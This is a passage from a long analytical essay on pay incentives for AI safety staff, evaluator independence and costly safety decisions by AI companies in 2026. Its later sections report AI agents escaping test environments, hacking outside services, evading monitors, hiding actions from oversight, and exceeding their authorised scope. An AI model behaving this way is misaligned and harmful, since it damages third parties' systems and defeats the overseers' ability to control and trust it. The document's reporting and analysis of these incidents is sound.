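Anthropic's founders could also pledge everything above a fixed amount instead of a percentage, as Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, did when he promised to donate all his earnings above £20,000 a year. A founder who promised to keep $200 million and donate the rest would lose nothing personally if the share price fell 10 per cent, because the causes he supports would bear the whole loss. If a donor-advised fund had already sold the donated shares, the fall would not affect those causes either.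 But World Journal reports that a founder must keep at least 2 per cent of the Class A shares he held at the listing to retain his say over Founder LLC's vote. For the average founder, that is about $400 million of stock at the listing price, so a 10 per cent fall would still cost him $40 million.

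## Proposals to pay safety staff independently of company value

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their shares. A company could also avoid giving the people who judge its models a financial stake by paying them in something other than its own shares. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to do this.

OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in stock-based pay in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts that average at about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before going public, and total stock-based pay at 46.2 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. Some researchers and engineers also received one-time bonuses of several million dollars that year, according to Calcalist.

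Anthropic's donation programme gives a rough idea of what its staff own. If about half of its 5,300 employees have pledged $23 billion of stock, the average pledge is worth almost $9 million, and most of them probably kept much more than they pledged. A few early employees must raise that average a lot. These figures don't separate safety staff from other employees, but companies have offered safety staff equity in the same way as other researchers.

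Google DeepMind's safety researchers hold shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet also earns money from search and advertising, so a two-month delay to one AI model should affect its share price less than a similar delay would affect Anthropic's.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Safety staff can also lose money by speaking openly after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who saw the document, wrote in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, "likely worth millions of dollars". Employees had 60 days to decide. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the tender offers in which they sold their units, so even those who kept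 their equity might have been unable to turn it into cash.

This was a much stronger incentive than the share price. Someone with $4 million of equity would lose $400,000 if the valuation fell by 10 per cent, but could have lost all of it by giving one critical interview. The threat also applied to former employees, who had no job to protect and could otherwise have told the public what they had seen.

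Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left in 2024 because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. A confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still limited what he could say. He later said he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

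After Piper's report, Altman said that OpenAI had never used the provision and that he had not known about it, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. In his full statement, which appears in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that the provision should never have been in any of the company's documents. But a threat can work without anyone carrying it out, because the company has no reason to cancel anyone's equity if every would-be critic signs and keeps quiet.

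OpenAI then told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. That should have protected Kokotajlo's units. The company also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. These changes protect only vested equity, so a safety researcher who resigns in protest still forfeits any unvested equity.

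### Who has proposed separate pay?

There are few explicit proposals. Since 2024, some AI safety researchers have argued in online forums that companies should pay risk evaluators in cash rather than shares. They consider this a basic precaution that needs no new technology or law. Others would go further and remove shares from the pay of all technical staff, or replace them with "windfall equity" that pays out only if AI turns out to be safe and hugely beneficial. Most of these ideas are a few sentences long, and nobody has published a full pay plan with a budget and a list of eligible jobs.

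Staff letters have concentrated on retaliation. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to withhold vested benefits as punishment for raising concerns about risk, but did not ask for safety staff to stop receiving shares.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, made a broader proposal. He thinks that when a company makes a momentous decision without public debate, people without a conflict of interest should at least take part, so that the decision isn't left entirely to those with vast amounts of money or power at stake. Paying some senior safety staff in cash would be one way to have people without such a conflict inside the company.

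### What a delay would cost a safety researcher

Suppose a researcher has $4 million of unvested shares and recommends a delay, which the company accepts. The delay cuts the company's valuation by 10 per cent, and it does not recover before her shares vest. Her recommendation also annoys her managers, who become 5 percentage points more likely to dismiss her before anything vests. The table compares her expected loss if she received the same $4 million in different forms.

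| Design | Loss from the fall in valuation | Expected loss from possible dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Company shares | $400,000 | $180,000 |
| Cash, paid on the same dates | None | $200,000 |
| Diversified fund, paid on the same dates | $8,000 | About $200,000 |
| Half cash, half deferred and tied to safety | None, and she may gain | About $200,000 |
| Company shares, but an independent board committee sets her pay | $400,000 | $180,000, or less if the committee must approve dismissals |
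| Fixed pay from an outside body | None | None, if the company has no influence over her employer |

The fund figure assumes that her company makes up 2 per cent of the fund and that the delay affects no other shares. If the delay also lowered the price of other AI-related shares by 2 per cent, and these made up 30 per cent of the fund, she would lose another $24,000, for a total of $32,000. That is still less than a tenth of what she would lose with ordinary shares, and the fund could exclude AI companies to reduce this loss.

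Paying her in cash removes the larger of her two losses but slightly increases the other, because she would lose $4 million instead of $3.6 million if she were dismissed after a delay. So a company that wants her to speak freely also has to protect her job, or at least the money she would lose with it.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its sensitive-information policies. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, cash salaries would not have eased those colleagues' fear.

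A company could promise to pay the full $4 million to any safety researcher it dismisses, unless the dismissal is for serious misconduct. Someone has to decide what counts as misconduct, or the promise would also protect an employee who leaked secrets, but it offers little protection if her managers decide. A board committee independent of her managers could settle such cases. It could also set her salary and bonus, so that the executive who wanted the launch does not decide what she earns the following year.

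The committee by itself does nothing about the $400,000. Its members might also own shares, as at least two directors elected by Anthropic's Trust do, and they would probably rely on her managers to tell them how good her work was. It would therefore work better alongside cash pay than instead of it.

### Would safety staff accept cash?

The most obvious objection to paying safety staff in cash is the cost. A company that replaced $1.5 million of shares a year for each of 200 safety staff would need an extra $300 million a year in cash. That is less than 1 per cent of the $45 billion that OpenAI expected to burn in 2026. OpenAI could afford it, though a smaller company might not be able to.

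It is harder to know whether the staff would want the cash. Anthropic's share price more than tripled between the insider sale in April 2026 and the listing in November. Someone who took cash instead of shares that April would have missed that growth, along with the chance to donate the shares through Anthropic's matching programme. A company can pay extra to make up for expected growth, but nobody knows in advance how much is enough, and people who join an AI company are likely to be optimistic about its shares.

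If the compensation is too low, good researchers who care about both safety and money will choose to build more capable models. The safety team might become less biased but less competent, which could be a bad trade. A diversified fund would give safety staff some growth, but not the chance of a fortune that attracts people to a successful start-up. Separate pay would also make it harder to move between safety and product work, and each company would have to decide who counts as safety staff, which is difficult for cases such as an engineer who spends a third of her time on tests.

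Some employees with shares argue that the money barely affects them. They say they never think about it when they recommend something costly, and that friends, status and a secure job influence them far more. The bargaining experiments give reason to doubt their claim about money, because the participants also thought themselves immune to the bias. The experiment with law students supports their claim about other influences, since the students became biased with no money at stake. Cash pay would still remove one source of bias, and a company can change its pay scheme more easily than it can change its employees' friendships.

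Another objection is that owning shares makes a safety researcher's warning more credible. A researcher who asks for a delay can tell her colleagues that it will cost her $400,000 too. If she has no shares, they may see her as an outsider who is spending their money. This could matter a great deal in a company where most employees own shares, because even an accurate warning helps only if people act on it.

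But a safety researcher's shares make her less credible when she recommends a release, and safety staff probably approve many more releases than they oppose. People outside the company also cannot easily tell which recommendations hurt its valuation. Some suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful. They would find a researcher with no shares easier to believe, whether she supported a release or opposed it. Inside the company, a good release process would not depend on how much money someone stood to lose by giving a warning, although real processes are not always that good.

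Shares can also give staff a say as owners. Anthropic's Class E shares give employees limited votes but no money, so staff could keep some say without a financial stake.

Paying a safety researcher in cash cannot change the financial stake of the executives she advises. If she estimates a 12 per cent chance of disaster, as in the opening chapter's example, executives who own shares would still gain financially from a release, as they would at any risk below 17 per cent. Separate pay for safety staff makes executives more likely to hear an accurate estimate, but they can still decide to release.

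### Paying for safe outcomes

Under the deferred design in the table, the researcher receives $2 million in cash, and the company holds the other $2 million for several years. She loses the deferred half if the model causes a serious incident. If a delay for further work reduces the chance of such an incident from 12 to 4 per cent, her deferred pay becomes worth $160,000 more on average, which gives her a financial reason to recommend the delay.

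A bonus for avoiding incidents also gives safety staff a reason to recommend delaying almost every release, since an unreleased model cannot cause an incident among customers. If the bonus depends on incidents that the company records, staff would also gain by not recording them. A company could reduce these problems by having outsiders decide what counts as an incident, but it would still be paying staff to reach a particular conclusion.

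Another approach is to pay for accurate forecasts. Suppose that she reports a probability r of a serious incident. Let x equal 1 if the incident happens and 0 if it does not, and let the company later pay her

A × [1 − (r − x)²],

where A is the largest amount she can receive. If she really believes the probability is q, reporting some other number costs her A × (r − q)² on average, so she does best by reporting q. With A set at $2 million, reporting 4 per cent when she believes 12 per cent costs her $12,800.

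This is far too little to outweigh a $400,000 loss on company shares, so the forecasting bonus works only if she holds few or no shares. It also does not correct a sincere mistake, because someone who has persuaded herself that the risk is 4 per cent expects to do best by reporting 4 per cent. She might become more accurate after seeing the results of many small forecasts. But if the company cancels a release, nobody finds out whether it would have ended in disaster, and the worst disasters are too rare to learn from this way.

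### What banks require

Banks have a similar conflict, because a risk officer may have to block a deal that would earn a trader a large bonus. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Stability Forum (now the Financial Stability Board), an international group of financial authorities, published *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* in April 2009. The principles say that risk and finance staff must be "compensated in a manner that is independent of the business areas they oversee" and that their pay should match the importance of their role.

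The Board added more detailed standards that September. Under these standards, banks should pay risk and compliance staff enough to attract qualified people, and judge them mainly on the goals of their own departments. For senior executives and others whose decisions create large risks, banks should defer 40 to 60 per cent of variable pay, such as bonuses, for at least three years. The European Union later wrote similar rules into law, and since 2013 its banking directive has required a bank's remuneration committee to directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. In 2018 the Board published further guidance on how banks could reduce or take back pay after misconduct.

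These rules still allow risk officers' pay to depend on the value of the bank. The 2009 standards recommend that senior staff receive more than half of their variable pay in shares or something similar. A risk officer who oversees the trading desk should not earn a bonus on its profits, but she may own shares in the bank. If the bank also has mortgages, credit cards and branches, the value of her shares depends only partly on the traders. At a company whose value depends almost entirely on its AI models, the business a safety employee oversees is nearly the whole company, so a rule with the same purpose would have to cover her shares.

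An experiment with loan officers supports the idea behind the rules. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) asked about 200 experienced loan officers in India to assess real past applications whose outcomes were already known, and randomly varied how the officers were paid. Officers rated the same loans as less risky when they earned more for approving loans than when their pay depended on how the loans performed. The incentives changed their stated view of the risk as well as their decisions. Deferring the payments weakened the benefits of paying for performance, so schemes that hold back safety bonuses for years may also be less effective.

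The experiment is closer to the AI researcher's position than the mock lawsuits were, because the officers had to estimate a risk. But the sums were small, and the officers' estimates could be checked against the loans' known outcomes.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored more than 70 large American banking groups on the strength of their risk management, partly by comparing the chief risk officer's pay with the chief executive's. Groups with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and less exposure to extreme losses. This suggests that paying safety staff much less than other executives would be a mistake. But the score combined pay with other features, such as the experience of the board's risk committee, and cautious banks may value risk officers more. The study does not show that risk officers do better work when they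 receive cash instead of shares.

The evidence on high pay is less encouraging for in-house lawyers. *Corporate General Counsel and Financial Reporting Quality* (Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam, 2015) found more aggressive accounting at companies with highly paid chief lawyers. Aggressive accounting can be legal, and companies that take more risks may hire more expensive lawyers. Still, the two studies suggest that high pay can give a gatekeeper authority or buy her cooperation. The safest reading for an AI company is to keep safety staff's salaries high and independent of the product's success.

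### Embedded evaluators and who pays them

A company can also give safety work to people it does not employ. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six companies then signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

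Anthropic has applied a stricter rule to independent evaluators than to its own safety staff. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, office space and roughly the same access that its own risk assessment teams have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and only evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish.

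METR does not accept money from the companies whose models it evaluates, or from their employees, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It raised $71 million in donations in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Its staff therefore lose no salary if Anthropic's valuation falls. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm it has also chosen as an evaluator, but says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has many other clients and could survive without the contract, but the people who manage the contract may still want to keep it.

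OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and temporary workspace. The pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, decides on any request for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and says its access is not "employee-like".

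Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role, mainly helping OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, looks a lot like contract work. A firm that might sell itself to the company it evaluates could have a much larger financial stake than its fees suggest.

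Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on similar risks. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher who is not on Apollo's pre-approved list can approach its assessors, but the assessors must inform OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with her. This difference would matter to the researcher with the unexplained test result, who might decide not to approach Apollo's assessors after the October dismissals. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI's control over whom assessors can speak to. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that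 assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Under OpenAI's arrangement, Transluce will send its full, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and can raise disagreements with it directly. This addresses a weakness of OpenAI's nonprofit control, because the committee can halt a release but might otherwise hear about an odd test result only from managers who want to launch. METR can criticise Anthropic in public, but Anthropic's trustees cannot order a delay even if they agree with METR.

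Financial independence does not make evaluators independent in every way. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time. These are fair criticisms, although people with no connection to the industry would be less likely to understand the models. ECGI, a corporate governance institute, published a related warning that decision-makers without a financial interest may be less conflicted but also less informed. Giving evaluators employee-like access partly addresses this problem, since they can read the raw test results instead of relying on a summary.

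Financial auditing is the older precedent for company-paid evaluation. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. They also warn that assessors who used to work at AI companies may still hold shares they cannot yet sell, or may hope for a job at a company they assess.

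Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned some of 473 factories to a different system. A central fund paid their auditors a fixed fee, the researchers chose which auditor went to which factory, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under this system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

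The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund. A chimney's emissions are also much easier to remeasure than the danger of an AI model. But the result suggests that it matters who chooses the evaluators as well as who pays them. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Fees from the banks fund some American bank supervisors, but the banks cannot choose their supervisors, refuse to pay or remove them after a critical report. AI companies could pay into a similar fund without controlling it, and a public body could assign the evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose themselves.

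## Costly safety decisions in 2026 and what they show

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up time or money for what they called safety reasons. OpenAI paused some training twice and shelved a new model. Anthropic also paused some training and refused terms that the US Defense Department wanted. But in February Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. No known account credits the OpenAI Foundation, its safety committee or Anthropic's trustees with any of the decisions to hold back, and Meta, which has no such overseers, delayed a model.

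### What would count as evidence

A decision shows that a check such as a profit cap restrained a company only if the decision left the company worse off overall and someone documented the check's role in it. Similar companies without the check should also tend to decide differently.

A delay can cost revenue and still be in the company's financial interest, because it may prevent a more expensive disaster. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $10 billion of revenue a year, so a two-week delay costs about $385 million. In the opening chapter's example, a disaster cut the company's valuation by $500 billion and did another $1 trillion of harm to outsiders. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the chance of that disaster.

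| Fall in the chance of disaster | Company's expected saving | Everyone's expected saving | Is a $385 million delay worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | $50 million | $150 million | No |
| 0.05 percentage points | $250 million | $750 million | For everyone together, but not for the company |
| 0.1 percentage points | $500 million | $1.5 billion | For both |

Only a delay like the one in the middle row tests a company's restraint. Even a company that cared only about profit would delay in the last row, which probably describes a company whose models have just broken into someone else's computers.

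There are few documents about the overseers. Fortune (2025) reported that Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. In the last column of the next table, "none" therefore means that no role is publicly known, though the overseers may have acted in private.

| Decision in 2026 | Who is known to have decided | Known cost | Known role of the overseers |
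|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | The company, which named no individuals | Two weeks of training on its latest models, and longer for its largest run | None |
| OpenAI's September training pause | The company | 11 days of training | None |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The company | A release planned for October | None |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | The company | Several weeks' use of those environments | None |
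| Anthropic refuses the Defense Department's terms | Dario Amodei announced it | A contract worth up to $200 million, with other business at risk | None |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | The board, under the policy's own rules | None immediately | The rules required the board to consult the trustees |

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety, according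 to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the July attack. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

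OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety policy, had already committed the company to pause development when a model reached the Critical level, Forlini reports. The pause is therefore evidence that OpenAI kept a written commitment at some cost. But OpenAI could probably have rewritten the policy, as Anthropic had rewritten its own in February.

The size of the cost is unclear. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources towards safety. Outside experts estimated that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the hack cost between $4 million and $15 million. The higher figure is about 0.03 per cent of the $45 billion in cash that OpenAI expected to burn in 2026, but the estimate excludes engineers' time and the effect of launching later. OpenAI kept working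 on products for customers, so the pause probably had little effect on existing sales.

Monitoring is a longer-lasting cost. OpenAI estimated that its new system for detecting dangerous behaviour adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the activity it monitors. A company that wanted only to calm the public could pause for two weeks and then save money by monitoring less, so whether OpenAI keeps paying for the monitoring will be better evidence of its priorities than the pause was.

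OpenAI also delayed Astra's release, but Fortune (2026) reports reasons that had little to do with the Foundation. OpenAI wanted a smooth launch after the July attack and submitted the model to the US government for review. Limiting the first release also gave the company time to add computing capacity for a very large model.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. It initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to, and that its written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient because Astra broke safety restrictions less often. That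 judgement may have been right, but the tests were ambiguous, and a financial stake could bias how a company interprets them.

OpenAI's second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It lasted 11 days and covered reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and resumed training on 1 October.

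OpenAI made this decision in a month when it was trying to raise $30 billion, so its need for capital did not prevent a short pause. No outside body is known to have approved the restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but as of late October neither evaluator had verified the fixes.

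The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October. According to Reuters' account of the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Losing a flagship release could easily cost more than either training pause. But businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the model may have been a poor product as well as a dangerous one.

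### Where was the Foundation?

OpenAI's posts of 18 August, 1 September and 3 September do not mention the Foundation or its safety committee. They describe a procedure in which the company's own safety, security and research teams receive the most serious alerts and must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible way to stop a runaway test, since a committee of part-time directors could not meet that quickly. Decisions such as a two-week pause or a cancelled launch leave enough time to consult the committee, which may have pressed for both.

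The OpenAI Foundation did take one public step, appointing Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees of Anthropic's Trust, to its board and safety committee in September. He also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano has spent years studying how to keep AI systems under control, so he is well placed to notice when an odd test result has been explained away in a report.

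In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage. The change may have weakened oversight by leaving nobody clearly responsible for this work, though it might also bring the work closer to the engineers who build the models. The committee oversees safety practices across the company, but its view of the change is not publicly known.

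### Anthropic's paused training and the Defense Department

Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In a 31 August post, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a simulated setting, such as a mock computer network, in which a model practises tasks.

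A wider pause could be expensive for Anthropic. The company expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is available in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). If a two-week pause left that capacity idle, Anthropic would waste about $1.4 billion. A pause limited to some environments costs far less, because the same computers can train models on safer tasks or serve customers.

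The Defense Department dispute is the clearest case of either company turning down money. Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not give up its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, which could also lose it business with other military suppliers. Amodei publicly refused in February, the department carried out the threat, and Anthropic sued. A federal court fight was still a risk to Anthropic's stock market listing that autumn, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an analysis by the software vendor AllMind.

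The contract was worth less than half a per cent of the $47 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in May. The threat to its other business mattered much more, and Anthropic knew about it when it refused, so the refusal is better evidence of a willingness to lose money than a pause after an accident. The refusal also brought some commercial benefits. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart within days, and Anthropic could tell customers and recruits that it had stood by its rules under pressure.

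It is less clear whether Anthropic's structure caused the refusal. Its public benefit status gave directors some legal protection, but the decision appears to have been Amodei's, and nobody is known to have credited the trustees. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours and said that its contract contained similar limits. Both companies had overseers with a duty to a public mission, yet they responded differently to the same customer. This suggests that the difference came from their leaders' convictions and commercial positions, although two companies are too few to settle the question.

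### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, promised that the company would pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this promise. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It committed instead to publishing safety roadmaps and reports on its models' risks.

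A serious argument for this change is that if Anthropic stops while equally capable competitors continue, it may lose revenue and influence without making the world much safer. But the new version releases Anthropic from pausing when competition is close. The opposing argument is that a company most needs a firm promise then, because that is when it has the strongest financial reason to continue.

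Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the policy's history with the company's valuation. Anthropic kept a binding commitment as its valuation rose from $4 billion to $183 billion in September 2025, then removed it at $380 billion. The article does not claim that the valuation caused the change, and the dates cannot show that it did. Anthropic's valuation rose so steeply that almost any change in 2026 would have coincided with a record valuation. Competitors' progress over the same period could explain the change equally well.

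The earlier policy required the board to consult the trustees before approving changes, but it gave them no veto. Directors elected by the Trust were not yet a majority of the board in February; they became one in April, when Vas Narasimhan joined. No trustee is known to have objected publicly. The trustees may have found the argument about competitors convincing, and because they own no shares, they did not stand to gain financially from accepting it. If they privately opposed the rewrite, they failed to stop it. This is the only decision in the table in which the rules gave the trustees a role, and it increased the company's commercial freedom.

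Six months later Anthropic paused some training anyway, so it was still willing to stop briefly after an incident. The old promise would have mattered more if Anthropic had needed to stop for a year while competitors caught up. In his September essay, Amodei called for the whole industry to pace its progress, and ten days later Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Both actions are consistent with the February policy. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

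### Meta, xAI and other reasons to pause

Meta has no controlling charity or independent trust. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, controls most of the votes and holds much of his fortune in its shares. In September he said Meta had delayed a Muse model because of safety and security concerns. He was suggesting at the time that the industry did not need to slow down together, so he had a reason to present the delay as proof that companies can restrain themselves. Still, if his account is accurate, he made the same kind of decision as OpenAI's managers, despite his financial stake and although no overseer could stop him.

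Meta can also bear a delay more easily because, like Alphabet, it has a large advertising business. Its example weakens the case that a company needs a charity or trust to make short delays, but it is little evidence of whether one would help a company that depends almost entirely on its next model.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, started in 2023 as a benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC later reported. The change shows that this legal form does little to protect a mission when the owners no longer want it and nobody outside can object, but it doesn't show what xAI would do with a dangerous model.

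SpaceX, which now owns xAI, devoted 38 pages of its prospectus to risks, while Anthropic devoted 93, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The comparison is imperfect because SpaceX is also a rocket company, and the length of a risk section depends partly on how cautious the lawyers are.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Any company would have legal and commercial reasons to stop after such incidents. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and each of them might sue or stop buying its products. Another incident could also bring stricter regulation or frighten customers away. These motives explain the timing of the pauses better than the oversight structures do, since the structures had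 existed for months or years before the pauses.

Leaders' convictions also remain a plausible explanation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that companies and countries should start building tools to coordinate the pace of development. OpenAI acted on similar concerns in February 2019, a month before it created its capped-profit company, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model it considered too dangerous to release all at once. OpenAI had no products then, so waiting cost it almost no revenue, but acting on the same convictions now costs much more.

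Oversight could have helped in ways the public can't see. OpenAI's managers might have paused partly because they expected the safety committee to object if they didn't, and its directors may find it easier to accept a delay because they must ignore shareholders' interests on safety questions. But Meta's delay shows that managers can reach similar decisions without these influences. The public evidence for 2026 supports the claim that AI companies will accept short delays after serious incidents, but it doesn't show that capped profits, equity pledges or nonprofit control caused those delays.

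### What Anthropic tells investors about giving up profit

A company that expects to make costly safety decisions can warn its investors. Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its prospectus that it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors do not serve stockholders alone. It also describes its approach to AI risk as "different" from "that of a typical company", Hindustan Times reports. These statements should make it harder for shareholders to complain that they weren't warned profit might come second.

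But Anthropic also gives investors reasons to expect that safety will rarely cost them much. According to Wang and Soni, the company calls safety work "resource-intensive" and says its returns are unclear, yet predicts that "the market will reward it". If that prediction is right, safety is a good investment rather than a sacrifice. Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research, but Wang and Soni note that it had earlier estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research computing, based on one week in July.

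Anthropic also tells investors that new models drive its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. A two-month delay would interrupt that cadence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* points out that Anthropic argues it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, even though more powerful AI is more likely to behave dangerously. By Anthropic's argument, almost any release can serve both the mission and the share price, so it is hard to identify one that Anthropic should refuse.

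Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus downplays both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. He believes the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. His criticism assumes that Anthropic would accept larger losses than it told investors. Its refusal of the Defense Department's terms supports that assumption, but its February rewrite makes it less certain. If the prospectus does understate this willingness, investors who expected safety to pay for itself would be more surprised by a long delay, and the share price could fall further.

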